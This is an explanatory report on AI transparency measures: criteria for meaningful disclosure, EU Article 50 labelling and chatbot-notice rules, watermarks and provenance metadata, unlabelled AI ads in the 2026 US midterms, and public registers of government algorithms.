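# Transparency measures for AI systems: case studies of what disclosure delivers in practice

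## What makes transparency about an AI system meaningful, and for whom?

Transparency about an AI system means telling people outside the team that runs it that the system exists, what it does, which data it works on, how often it errs, or why it reached a particular decision. Public authorities use AI to decide on benefits and issue parking fines, employers use it to sort job applicants, and online platforms use it to remove posts. The people affected rarely see this happen. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) calls transparency the most widely cited principle in AI ethics. Laws in the European Union and California now require several forms of it.

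Transparency as a policy idea is much older than AI. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) traces one of its roots to a 1766 Swedish law that gave publishers access to government records. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) dates its use as an American policy tool back to at least the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Lawyers tend to use "transparency" when a government releases information about itself and "disclosure" when the state requires private parties to release information, although *Targeted Transparency* (2021) notes that some scholars use the words interchangeably. The distinction is hard to apply to AI because a private supplier may well own the model behind a city's decision.

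### Kinds of measure, kinds of recipient

A transparency measure is any arrangement that gives someone outside the operating team information about an AI system in use. Examples include a label on a chatbot, a city's public list of its algorithms, a letter explaining a refused claim, and source code that a judge orders a company to give to an expert. Usually, either of two organisations might supply the information: the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it on or for other people. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is a deployer, and it may know no more than its patients about how the model was developed.

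Proactive disclosure is information that the developer or deployer publishes without being asked. Requested disclosure responds to a demand, such as a freedom-of-information request or a court order. The requester has to know enough to ask, but can choose the question.

Measures also differ in whether they concern a system in general or one decision. An explanation of her own case can show a claimant a mistake in her file that a general description cannot, but it cannot show that the system flags one district twice as often as the next. Nicolas Suzor and colleagues drew this distinction in 2019 for content moderation, the removal of posts by online platforms. According to the summary of their work in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), a user needs to learn what triggered a removal and why, while detecting bias across many removals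 requires giving some other audience large-scale data on individual decisions.

The recipient of a disclosure can mean its intended audience or whoever actually uses it, and the two often differ. Members of the public can avoid a product, complain or vote. An affected person, such as a rejected applicant, can appeal. An intermediary (a journalist, researcher, lawyer, union or campaign group) can turn raw disclosures into something others can use. A deployer can refuse to buy a system or switch it off, and a regulator can order changes. The same document may therefore be useless to one recipient and decisive for another. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of explanations for clinicians, which use clinical terms and help doctors make decisions. Patients benefit only indirectly, through better care.

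### The disclosure cycle

Disclosure usually has an effect only when people act on the information. Weil and colleagues describe a successful disclosure law as an "action cycle". People must see the new information, understand it and change their choices because of it. The organisation that disclosed it must then notice those changes and respond by reducing the risk or improving the service. Success therefore depends on two separate groups changing their behaviour in ways the law does not directly require.

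Restaurant hygiene grades show the cycle at its best. An inspector checks the kitchen and posts a letter grade, some diners avoid restaurants with a C, and the owner therefore has a reason to clean up. It helps that the grade is a single letter, that another restaurant is close by, and that restaurants do not grade themselves. *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) points out that Los Angeles County's grades would not work without the county's health inspections.

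*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen American and international disclosure laws and found that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. Organisations may also respond to disclosure laws in harmful ways. Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals required to report some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow, or discourage high-risk patients from coming.

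*Transparency Policies* sets out the conditions under which disclosure has a fair chance of working, several of which are hard to meet for AI. People must agree on how to measure the problem. Recipients must be willing and able to make better choices, and disclosers must be able to improve. Uneven results must also be tolerable, because disclosure protects only those who use it. The US Congress banned leaded petrol instead of requiring labels because lead harms children's brains and legislators would not accept leaving some communities exposed.

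In a market, the cycle depends on consumer choice, but many AI systems give people no choice. A welfare claimant, for example, cannot take her claim to a rival office. Murray-Rust and colleagues quote the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's point that "transparency has limited consequences when the choice is nil". In such cases, pressure has to come from an appeal, a lawsuit, bad press, an election or a regulator's order.

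Low readership is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that a disclosure has failed, because the disclosure can still have an effect if the discloser expects that someone might read it. According to research that Weil and colleagues cite, some American chemical companies began to cut their toxic pollution once the law made them report it, before the press or the public had reacted. Water agencies did something similar.

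### Five criteria

Whereas the cycle concerns what people must do with information, other work concerns the qualities the information must have. *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report on scientific data from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, states, "Mere disclosure of data has very little value per se." The report takes this point from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a member of its working group. It asks that data be accessible (people can find them), intelligible (the people who want to scrutinise them can follow them), assessable and usable. Assessable, the least obvious of the four, means that readers can tell whether a claim rests on evidence or speculation, how competent its source is, and who paid for the work.

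Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 definition, as reported by Murray-Rust and colleagues, calls for information that is accurate, complete and representative, relevant to whoever is holding the operator to account, and comprehensible to them. Murray-Rust and colleagues ask whether a proposed AI transparency measure is technically possible to produce, connects to the lives of the people affected, and supports the potential for action. They draw on a distinction by David Heald, a scholar of public administration, between nominal transparency, where information is disclosed but its audience cannot understand or use it, and effective transparency, where the audience can.

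Put together, these sources yield five criteria.

1. Completeness: the information covers what the recipient needs for the purpose at hand.
2. Accuracy: it is true of the system as it now runs, and somebody other than the discloser can check it.
3. Understanding by the recipient: the actual recipient, with the time and training that person has, can follow it.
4. Ability to act on the information: the recipient has a choice, a right or a power that the information helps to exercise.
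5. Effect on the system or its operator: something about the system, or about how its operator behaves, changes as a result.

The requirements that disclosure be complete and accurate come from Cobbe's definition, and the requirement that outsiders can check it comes from the Royal Society's demand for assessable data. Understanding corresponds to what O'Neill and the Royal Society call intelligibility. The ability to act comes from the work on civic AI, and effect is the second half of the disclosure cycle, which is the discloser's part.

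Each criterion in the list usually depends on the one before it, but the chemical companies met the fifth without meeting the third. Walmsley argues in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that people may be able to challenge an AI system's decision even where nobody fully understands how the system works. For example, a claimant who can prove that her income record is wrong does not need to know how the model used it. Understanding and the ability to act therefore need separate tests.

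### A fraud score, step by step

Suppose a city welfare office runs a model that gives every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100. If a claimant scores above 80, the office stops their payments and an investigator calls. The office publishes a web page about the model.

The page correctly lists twelve of the fourteen kinds of data that the model uses to calculate the score. It omits changes of address and the language of the application form, the two that a discrimination lawyer would look for first.

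Suppose the office adds them, and the page also gives a hit rate of 60 percent, meaning that six of every ten people the model flags have committed fraud. The page now has everything a reader would want, but the hit rate, its most important number, is wrong. It comes from the developer's own test on old files. When the model was in operation last year, it flagged 2,000 people and investigators found fraud in 300 cases, or 15 percent.

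The office corrects the number and also posts the full technical documentation. A claimant whose payments have stopped opens it and finds a coefficient of 0.31 on "residential mobility". The documentation is complete and accurate, but she doesn't realize that it concerns her.

So the office starts sending letters. Hers gives a score of 84 and lists three changes of address within a year, which added 11 points. Without them, she would have scored 73 and heard nothing. She understands this at once and spots the error, since she moved only once and a clerk entered the move three times. But she can't do anything about it yet, because the office hears appeals only after an investigation ends, months from now.

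Suppose the claimant has the right to correct her record within a week. Once it shows one move instead of three, her score falls to 76 and her payments resume. This solves her problem, but the model still counts duplicate entries as moves, and next month it flags other claimants for the same reason. The office fixes the underlying error only when a legal-aid group collects sixty letters like hers, notices the duplicates, and reports the pattern to the city's auditor, who makes the office clean up its address data.

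### Three gaps between a rule and its purpose

Unlike the welfare office, real disclosers often don't act in good faith or keep fixing things, and in those cases how the rule is written matters a great deal. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways disclosure rules fail into three gaps. The paper covers training data, the material a model learns from, but the scheme also fits other disclosure rules.

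The specification gap is the difference between a rule's goal and the disclosures it requires. Whether a disclosure is complete depends on what the information is for. If the city council wanted to prevent discrimination but required only a list of data types, the office could comply fully without revealing whether the score discriminates, because judging that requires the rate of flags for each group of claimants.

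The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what disclosers truthfully report. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with food labels, a relevant example because advocates of AI transparency have long asked for "nutrition labels" for AI. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, it found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sample. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained two court injunctions for misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. Any competent laboratory can measure vitamin content, so this record is a reason to worry about statements that outsiders cannot test.

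The impact gap occurs when information is true and sufficient but still changes nothing. Shen and colleagues name three conditions for closing it: the audience can absorb the information, better alternatives exist, and the resulting pressure pushes companies in the right direction. Sesame labeling in the United States shows how the third condition can fail. After the law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company runs less risk of a penalty by declaring too much than too little. This left people with a sesame allergy fewer foods they could trust.

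### The case against relying on transparency

Shen and colleagues want better disclosure rules, but other critics, including Ananny and Crawford, doubt the whole approach. Ananny and Crawford dispute the assumption that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. The most damaging of the ten limitations they list concerns power. Exposure works through shame or sanction, so it has little effect on an organisation that can withstand being seen. Their example is the data-broker industry, which trades in personal information and has so far withstood calls to open it up. If a bad practice continues after it is exposed, people may become more cynical.

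Several of their other points apply directly to AI. An organisation can hide an important page among thousands of unimportant ones. Disclosure leaves individuals to find, read and judge the information, which not everyone has time to do. Even complete source code and training data show a system only at one moment, and it may have changed by the following week. Engineers with full access to a model sometimes cannot explain why it fails, so giving outsiders access does not guarantee an explanation.

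Sceptics often cite a 2011 consumer-law article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider on the failure of mandated disclosure. According to Shen and colleagues, the article found that most people consider the flood of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. American home loans, for example, can come with 50 different disclosure forms, yet these do not stop predatory lending.

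Disclosure may also damage what it is meant to reveal. O'Neill (2006), in *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, observed that many British institutions seemed to have lost public trust over fifteen years of transparency requirements, and asked how confident anyone could be that transparency supports trust. She has also argued that people who must give reasons in public will make up presentable ones. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, adds that honest experts may do something worse and act only on reasons that outsiders can follow. For example, a caseworker who has to justify every decision to overrule a fraud score by choosing a reason from a drop-down menu may stop overruling the scores.

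Ananny and Crawford show conceptually how transparency can fail, but they don't estimate how often it does. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is limited to disclosures that ordinary people must read before making a choice. The objection is strong in those cases but not decisive. Fung and colleagues argue that restaurant hygiene grades succeed partly because they make restaurants easy to compare. The objection also applies less well to data journalists and regulators' inspectors, who are in a very different position from a borrower with 50 forms to read.

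### Intermediaries as the working audience

Much of the case for AI transparency now rests on intermediaries who can interpret disclosures for the public. Shen and colleagues accept that full disclosures would overwhelm average consumers, and conclude that mandates should target journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain them. *Transparent to whom?* makes the stronger claim that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

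Examples from outside AI suggest that disclosure can help people who never read what is disclosed. In May 2011 a severe gut infection broke out in Hamburg and spread to other countries, affecting about 4,000 people and killing more than 50. Scientists in China and Hamburg analysed the bacterium and released a draft genome for anyone to use. The sequence meant nothing to patients, but within a week specialists around the world had filed about two dozen reports on it. According to the Royal Society, their results came in time to help contain the outbreak. American mortgage data work in a similar way. Banks must report their lending, and community groups search the reports for signs of discrimination, so few borrowers need to read them. A separate law, the Community Reinvestment Act, gives the groups a reason to keep checking and the banks a reason to care about what they find. Fung and colleagues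 treat this combination of public data and legal pressure as a model for other disclosure laws.

A transparency tool can be useful to a group even when it doesn't help an individual. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that many citizens find freedom-of-information requests opaque, both in the procedure and in what comes back. A committed citizens' group, however, can use these requests to get and interpret the information it cares about.

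This changes how one should read surveys of public understanding. Smith and colleagues questioned 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Only 28 percent of users felt that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers. Just 29 percent of users knew of system cards, documents in which developers set out a product's uses, tests and risks, compared with 73 percent of builders. The sample came from an online panel and personal contacts, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but the differences are large. On the intermediary view, users need not read system cards themselves if somebody else reads them on their behalf. Builders are an odd choice for this role, because a document read mostly by other developers has an informed audience but not necessarily a critical one.

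Weil and colleagues caution that intermediaries may have agendas that differ from those of the people they claim to represent. Intermediaries also need money, skilled staff, data in a form they can analyse, and somewhere to take their findings. Fung (2013) argues that social, political and economic structures must allow individuals and groups to act on what they learn. If no court or regulator has power over a system, a newspaper story about it may lead to no further action. A campaign group also cannot stand in for the person whose case it is. The legal-aid lawyers in the fictional city eventually got the address data cleaned, but the claimant's rent was due on the first of the month, and she needed a letter she could understand and a week to answer it.

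## Do labels tell people when they are seeing or talking to AI?

The two transparency measures aimed at the general public, the widest audience, are also the simplest. A label on a picture, video, recording or article tells people that AI made or altered it, and a notice in a chatbot tells them that they are talking to a machine. Almost anyone can understand these disclosures, so the hard questions are whether people see them in time and whether the information helps them.

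### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has required both measures since 2 August 2026. The Act's duties to disclose training data and safety information are separate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest account of what Article 50 means in practice, but they do not bind the courts. The Act calls a developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that commissions a system and offers it under its own name.

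| Duty | Who must meet it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Developer | The interaction is obviously with AI |
| Mark AI-made or AI-altered images, video, audio and text so that software can recognise them, and make a detector available | Developer | Standard editing aids; changes that do not substantially alter the original |
| Label deep fakes so that people can see or hear the label | Deployer | Evident art, fiction and satire need only a less intrusive label |
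| Label AI-made or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text and a publisher takes editorial responsibility for it |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Deployer | Uses that the law permits for dealing with crime |

Uses that the law authorises for investigating crime are exempt from the other four duties too, but a police chatbot that takes reports from the public must still identify itself. A company that breaks any of the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

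Only the marking duty came with a grace period. Developers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, while chatbot notices and deployers' labels had to be in place from August. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page describes the grace period as also covering deployers' labels, but the guidelines, which are later and more exact, limit it to marking. It is too early to judge compliance with the marking rule, because the generators that were already popular in the summer came under it only in December.

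A deep fake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" to include people and scenes that could plausibly exist, and it does not require intent to deceive. A synthetic politician giving a speech counts, and an advertisement that makes a product look better than it is may also count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

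Under the rule on text, a newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it, though a quick grammar check isn't enough. Media companies that sign the code of practice can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). In effect, a label means that nobody responsible has checked the article, and an article without one may still have been written by AI.

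The code is voluntary and gives companies an easier way to show that they comply with the law. It has separate sections for developers and deployers, and offers an optional EU icon for labels. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The 103 signatories of the developers' section included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but not Midjourney or TikTok's owner ByteDance, which also make widely used generators. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and should expect more questions from regulators.

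### How a mark travels, and where it gets lost

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a realistic video of a mayor taking a bribe and posts it online. The information that the video is synthetic has to survive several steps to reach the viewer.

An AI tool can attach a signed record to a video it produces. The best-known standard for this is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software computes a hash, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the video. It puts the hash and the name of the tool into a record, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the video has changed since. However, the record is stored in the file's metadata, not in the images themselves, so screen recordings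 and many format conversions remove it.

A watermark puts the signal into the content itself, for example as pixel changes too small for a viewer to notice but that a detector can find. It usually survives compression and cropping better than metadata does, but it holds much less information and is useless to anyone without the right detector.

The European Commission wants marks to withstand ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as current technology allows. It describes only narrow cases in which less robust metadata would be enough, such as a car navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle.

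When the user uploads the video, the platform commonly re-encodes it into several sizes, which discards the metadata unless the platform's engineers have arranged to keep it. A platform that keeps the metadata still has to read it and decide what to show. It might put a label over the video, hide the information behind a menu, or display nothing.

Article 50 doesn't apply to the platform here, because a company that only distributes other people's content is neither a developer nor a deployer under the Act. The European Commission "strongly" encourages such a company to preserve marks and labels but doesn't require it to. Other EU laws, notably the Digital Services Act, may add obligations. Meta signed the code's section for developers, which covers the marks its own AI tools add, not what Facebook shows its users.

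The person who posted the video may also fall outside the rules, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The Commission's examples of exempt use include individuals who make deep fakes and spread them on social media. The video of the mayor could therefore reach millions of people without a visible label and without anyone breaching Article 50. Other laws, such as those on defamation, might apply, but they would not require a label.

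The required detector does little to close this gap. The Act requires that people get the information by their first exposure. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to check a file opens the detector. A mark therefore mainly serves people who are already suspicious, such as fact-checkers and researchers, and any platform that chooses to look for it. This makes it a measure for intermediaries, although the law's stated purpose is to help people in general recognise AI content.

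Professional deployers have a stricter duty. An advertising agency that makes a deep fake cannot rely on the invisible mark and must add a label that people notice without a special tool. If viewers are likely to join partway through, a label at the start is not enough. A label that is part of the picture survives re-encoding, but someone can still crop it out.

### The 2026 midterm advertisements

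The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a useful case study because researchers counted the labels on AI-made advertisements. No federal law required these labels. According to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), 29 states had laws on election deepfakes in effect in August, while courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's. Most such laws require a disclaimer. One statute quoted in WashU Law's *Political Media* requires the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." A few states go further, such as Minnesota, which bans some unauthorised deepfakes of candidates close to an election, even with a disclaimer.

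The most detailed count comes from *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. By early September, the group had found 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with total spending of just under $80 million. Sixty-nine percent had no disclaimer, and these accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Spending averaged roughly $550,000 per unlabelled advertisement and $350,000 per labelled one, so voters probably saw more unlabelled material than the number of advertisements suggests.

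The proportion of videos without a disclosure barely changed as the election approached. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported for Fortune that the project had found 220 videos by 11 October, more than 70 percent of them without a disclosure. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives a post-election spending total of $187 million, over 3,000 times the figure for 2024.

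The true share of AI advertisements without a label is probably higher than 70 percent. The Wesleyan Media Project found its examples by following news reports, watching for AI visuals, and searching for advertisements with an AI disclaimer. The last method can find only labelled advertisements. The project counts an unlabelled one only if a coder or reporter notices something odd, which is less likely when the fake is convincing. The project calls its tally an undercount.

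But a missing label isn't always a deception or a breach of the law. The count includes videos in which AI only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, as well as videos with fabricated speech. Rogelberg describes an advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico said the campaign was lying about him.

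The Paxton advertisement would very likely need a label under Article 50. A politician making a speech is one of the European Commission's standard examples of a deep fake, and evident satire also needs disclosure, though a less intrusive one. The handshake might count too, since the people in it could plausibly exist. The EU rule therefore covers more than the worst cases, but it puts the same label on a stock shot and an invented confession.

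American state disclosure laws made less difference than their number suggests. In *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in September that the laws had not stopped campaigns from leaving out disclosures. Many apply only for a set period before an election, and Axios describes the result as a patchwork in which voters' protection depends on where they live. Voters who learned that an unlabelled video was synthetic often found out because a journalist or researcher had identified it.

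### What a label does to the viewer

Campaigns also have a reason not to label. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) ran an experiment, described by the elections site FiftyPlusOne, that added AI disclaimers to various real and fake videos. Viewers were significantly more distrustful of a video that carried a disclaimer, meaning the difference is unlikely to be due to chance but not necessarily large. They were also more sceptical of its message, and they paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers.

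If this result holds in real campaigns, labelling an advertisement puts a candidate at a disadvantage against rivals who don't label theirs, so voluntary labelling is unlikely to last long. Many consultants don't seem to object to disclosed AI in principle. FiftyPlusOne also reports survey results in which 68 percent of Republican-aligned consultants, 56 percent of Democratic-aligned consultants and 41 percent of nonpartisan ones considered AI-generated advertisements with disclosure ethical. Yet most of the advertisements the Wesleyan researchers found had no label.

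Extra distrust is good for the public when the video is a fabrication and bad when its message is true. An AI label describes how a video was made, but viewers may well read it as a judgment of the video's honesty. A charity that uses AI to disguise a genuine witness's face may lose credibility for doing so, while a politician who lies in an ordinary video gets no label.

A more informative label could help viewers distinguish between different uses of AI. An earlier draft of the code of practice from the European Commission (2026) proposed a simple common icon first and an interactive version later, with a second layer showing what AI had changed. The draft cited promising research on how such labels affect trust, but acknowledged that not every deployer would have the technology.

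Labels also affect how people judge unlabeled content. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 political videos in someone's feed are AI-made, and that 30 of those 100 are labeled, about the rate in the midterms. Of the 970 unlabeled videos, 70 are AI-made, or 7.2 percent. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a video is AI-made only from 10 percent to about 7, which is almost no reassurance. If 95 of the 100 were labeled, the figure would be 5 out of 905, or about half of one percent, and a missing label would be useful evidence that a video isn't AI-made.

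Viewers may get used to seeing labels and start to treat unlabelled videos as authentic long before labelling is reliable enough to justify this. Researchers who study warnings on false news call this the implied truth effect. In the example, a viewer who made this mistake would accept 70 of the 100 synthetic videos as real, perhaps with more confidence than if labels did not exist.

Labels also help least with content that can mislead people who know it is fake. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, describes an online advertisement, viewed millions of times, that appears to show Talarico wearing a dress and singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". Few viewers can have thought he recorded it. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an advertisement as AI may still absorb its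 misinformation. He also worries about voters who respond by no longer believing anything. More labels would do little for voters who already recognise the advertisement as AI, and could lead more voters to stop believing anything.

### Notices in chatbots

A chatbot notice appears inside the conversation it describes, so unlike a mark on a video, it doesn't have to stay attached to content as it is shared. The European Commission wants a clear statement at or before the first exchange. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or announcing that "services on this website use AI". The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks or seems confused about what they are talking to. An AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract must disclose whom it is acting for.

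The narrow exception for obvious cases covers coding tools for professional programmers and characters in a single-player video game, but not a helpdesk chatbot open to the public. A bigger gap arises when a person uses AI to write to someone else. If a customer service worker asks an AI tool for a reply, reviews it properly and sends it, nobody has to tell the customer that AI wrote it. Human review also removes the need for disclosure in newspaper articles.

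The stated purpose of the notice is to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too heavily on the system. How much it helps depends on whether they also know how reliable the system is and have an alternative to it. The notice matters little to someone asking about a shop's opening hours. A customer asking whether her insurance covers a burst pipe has good reason to check the answer, but the notice does not include the chatbot's error rate, so she cannot tell how much checking is worthwhile. She may prefer to speak to a person, but Article 50 gives her no right to do so, and if the insurer has closed its phone line, she has to keep using the chatbot.

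Repeated reminders are more contentious. The European Commission thinks that one prominent notice will be enough in most cases, but that periodic reminders will probably be needed for children and older people, users in emotional distress, financial, legal and health advice, and AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner). It also warns about "banner blindness", the tendency to stop noticing a message that appears too often, but cites no study showing when reminders stop helping.

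Whether it helps to remind people that they are talking to AI probably depends on what is going wrong. An elderly man on the phone to a realistic synthetic voice may forget the announcement at the start of the call, or never have taken it in, and a reminder corrects his false belief. A woman who has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year already knows that it is software, so a reminder gives her no new information, and if it arrives while she is describing a bereavement, she may take it as a rebuff. It might still do her some good by interrupting a four-hour session, but a suggestion to take a break might work just as well.

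A test of whether users remember the notice would not detect this difference. In the man's case, the relevant outcomes are whether callers know what they are talking to and whether they act on bad advice. For the companion, they are how long people use it, how they feel afterwards, and whether they see more or less of their friends.

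## Who uses public registers of government algorithms?

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms an organisation uses, with a standard description of each. Unlike a chatbot notice, which appears in front of the person it concerns, a register only helps people who look something up. Helsinki and Amsterdam opened the best-known early registers in 2020 so that residents could find out what their city's software did and which data it used. National registers soon followed. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) draws on a list of 83 registers around the world, run by governments, universities, civil society groups and companies.

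Scholars disagreed about the city registers from the start. According to Arriagada and Garrido, the philosopher Luciano Floridi thought in 2020 that the registers could help people manage increasingly complex cities. A year later, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued that a list of the city's own algorithms draws attention away from privately owned systems that handle public information. Both arguments depend on who reads the registers and what they do with the information.

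### What an entry contains

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is an unusually detailed form that public bodies fill in for each tool. It covers who is responsible for the tool, why they use it, how its output is used in decisions, the technical design, the data, and the risks. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Government Digital Service, 2025) lists an entry for a risk rating of garages that carry out the MOT, Britain's annual vehicle safety test. Inspectors use the rating to decide which garages to visit first. A garage owner who finds the entry learns that the rating exists and what it is for, but not her own rating, because the register describes tools rather than individual decisions.

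Other registers require less information. A Chilean entry lists the tool's name, the institution that uses it, its objective, its launch date, its funding, whether it uses personal data, and links to the sources. The European Commission's register adds the type of AI, the area of government and whether the project is still running. Arriagada and Garrido looked for four kinds of accountability information and found one in the Chilean register, one in the Commission's and two in the British one. None of the three registers published source code, partly because of concerns that hackers would exploit it.

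A register entry describes how a system is supposed to work. The Dutch national register has an entry for the probation service's risk algorithm, for example, but readers would have to inspect the formula itself to tell whether it is correct.

### Three registers in late 2024

Arriagada and Garrido wrote their study for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that was then merging with the OECD. They chose three registers with very different owners. For each, they interviewed a member of the team that ran it, and they spoke to six other people who had contributed information or used the data. They also spent a month examining each website as a visitor would. The table shows what they found in autumn 2024.

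| | Chile | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Algoritmos Públicos | Public Sector Tech Watch | ATRS repository |
| Run by | A university laboratory | European Commission | Central government |
| Main source of information | Press reports, tenders, official websites | Press reports, submissions, some interviews | A form completed by the body using the tool |
| Tools listed | 101 | 1,666, of which 1,342 used AI | 9 |
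| Fields per entry | 17 to 19 | 46 | 37 to 72 |
| Whole list downloadable | Yes | Yes | No |

The registers differ in size largely because the teams collect information differently. The Commission's staff can add a project after reading a press release. The British team has to wait for a department to gather details from several people, which takes weeks and sometimes months, and then get the text approved. The British register had 9 very detailed entries, compared with 1,666 less detailed ones in the Commission's.

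Each method also produces its own kind of error. The Chilean team relied on public sources because freedom-of-information requests were expensive and often went unanswered. In 2021, however, it worked with the country's Transparency Council, a public body that oversees access to information, and used formal requests to identify 90 automated systems in government. Only 11 of them had any public information, so a search of newspapers and websites would have missed almost nine in ten.

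The Commission's register had the opposite problem at least once, when it listed a project by Italy's anti-corruption authority that had never gone beyond a pilot. An academic who had picked the project from the database to study discovered this, and kept using the register but trusted it less. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the register's method makes more such errors likely, because an authority that announces a new tool in a press release has little reason to issue another when it drops the idea. Arriagada and Garrido add that all three teams put finding new tools ahead of updating old entries.

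In the UK, the body that uses a tool writes the entry, and the ATRS team checks that it is understandable and has no obvious gaps. The team does not test whether the entry is true. One member told the interviewers that the team thinks of the records as "communications products" and expects departments to approve them much as they would a press release, with press officers, lawyers and senior officials all reading the draft. An official who wanted to disclose that a tool performs badly on some applicants would need all of these reviewers to accept the disclosure.

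### Who opens them, and why

Arriagada and Garrido identified public officials, academics, journalists and university teachers as users. Officials mostly wanted ideas, and the Commission's team says its register is most often used by public bodies looking for technology that might solve a problem of their own. In Chile, a woman from the hospital in Melipilla contacted the university team and ended up meeting the people who had built a system for another hospital. Academics browsed for case studies, journalists looked into how the state automates decisions, and university teachers used entries as examples in courses on digital democracy.

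Government staff often use a public register as a catalogue of software, although its advocates present it as a way to hold government to account. The Commission's team said that transparency about algorithms was not among its goals. Critics can still read the same spreadsheet, but its use as a catalogue affects what the staff collect for it. An official looking for software wants to know what a tool does and whom to call, and is much less interested in how often it wrongly flags a claimant.

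Ordinary citizens hardly appear in the study. One academic who used the Commission's register thought they were probably "cut out" of it unless civil society organisations acted as intermediaries. To get the data from the Commission's research catalogue, users had to search among 3,654 collections and download a file. The Chilean website was much more accessible, with pictures and plain language, yet interviewees considered its information suitable for specialists too. Most of its visits followed press coverage, which suggests that even a well-designed register needs others to bring it readers.

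Nine interviews can show that people use the registers in a particular way but not how common that use is, and three were with people who ran the registers. The Chilean team checked its visitor figures only about twice a year, and the British team had no access to such figures. Arriagada and Garrido found little evidence of who read the British records or why.

For people who want to challenge a system, a register is mostly useful as a starting point. An entry gives the names of the tool and the office that runs it, which someone needs to make a freedom-of-information request. A member of the Chilean team described someone learning that an algorithm exists, using the access law to get the details, and then perhaps filing a complaint. The team thinks the register doesn't achieve accountability alone, "but it helps".

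There is little evidence that registers change the systems they list. People who ran registers said that developers sometimes noticed ethical problems, such as bias, when they had to explain their tool's purpose and how they had built it. This is plausible, and it would work even if nobody read the entry, much as some chemical companies cut their pollution as soon as they had to report it. But the claim comes from people with a stake in the registers, and Arriagada and Garrido give no example of a tool that anyone changed as a result. The clearest effect they report is on policy. The Chilean findings helped persuade the Transparency Council to draft rules on what public bodies should disclose, but after some debate it published them as recommendations in August 2024.

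### What citizens asked for

The British government asked members of the public what they wanted before it designed its form. The research firm BritainThinks recruited 36 people, of whom 32 completed three rounds of online tasks and group discussions in April and May 2021. The firm's report, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), explains that most of them knew so little about government algorithms that an ordinary survey would have been pointless, so the researchers gave them three examples to think through: software that scores video interviews for a public-sector job, a police system that predicts where officers will be needed, and a car park that checks number plates.

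The participants wanted everything to be available but did not expect to read it unless they had a problem with a decision. As they worked through the examples, they settled on two tiers of information. The first covered what the algorithm does, why the authority uses it, and how to ask a question. They thought the authority should give this to the people affected before or when they encounter the system. The second covered everything else, such as the data, the risks and the role of human staff, and could go on a website for anyone who wanted it.

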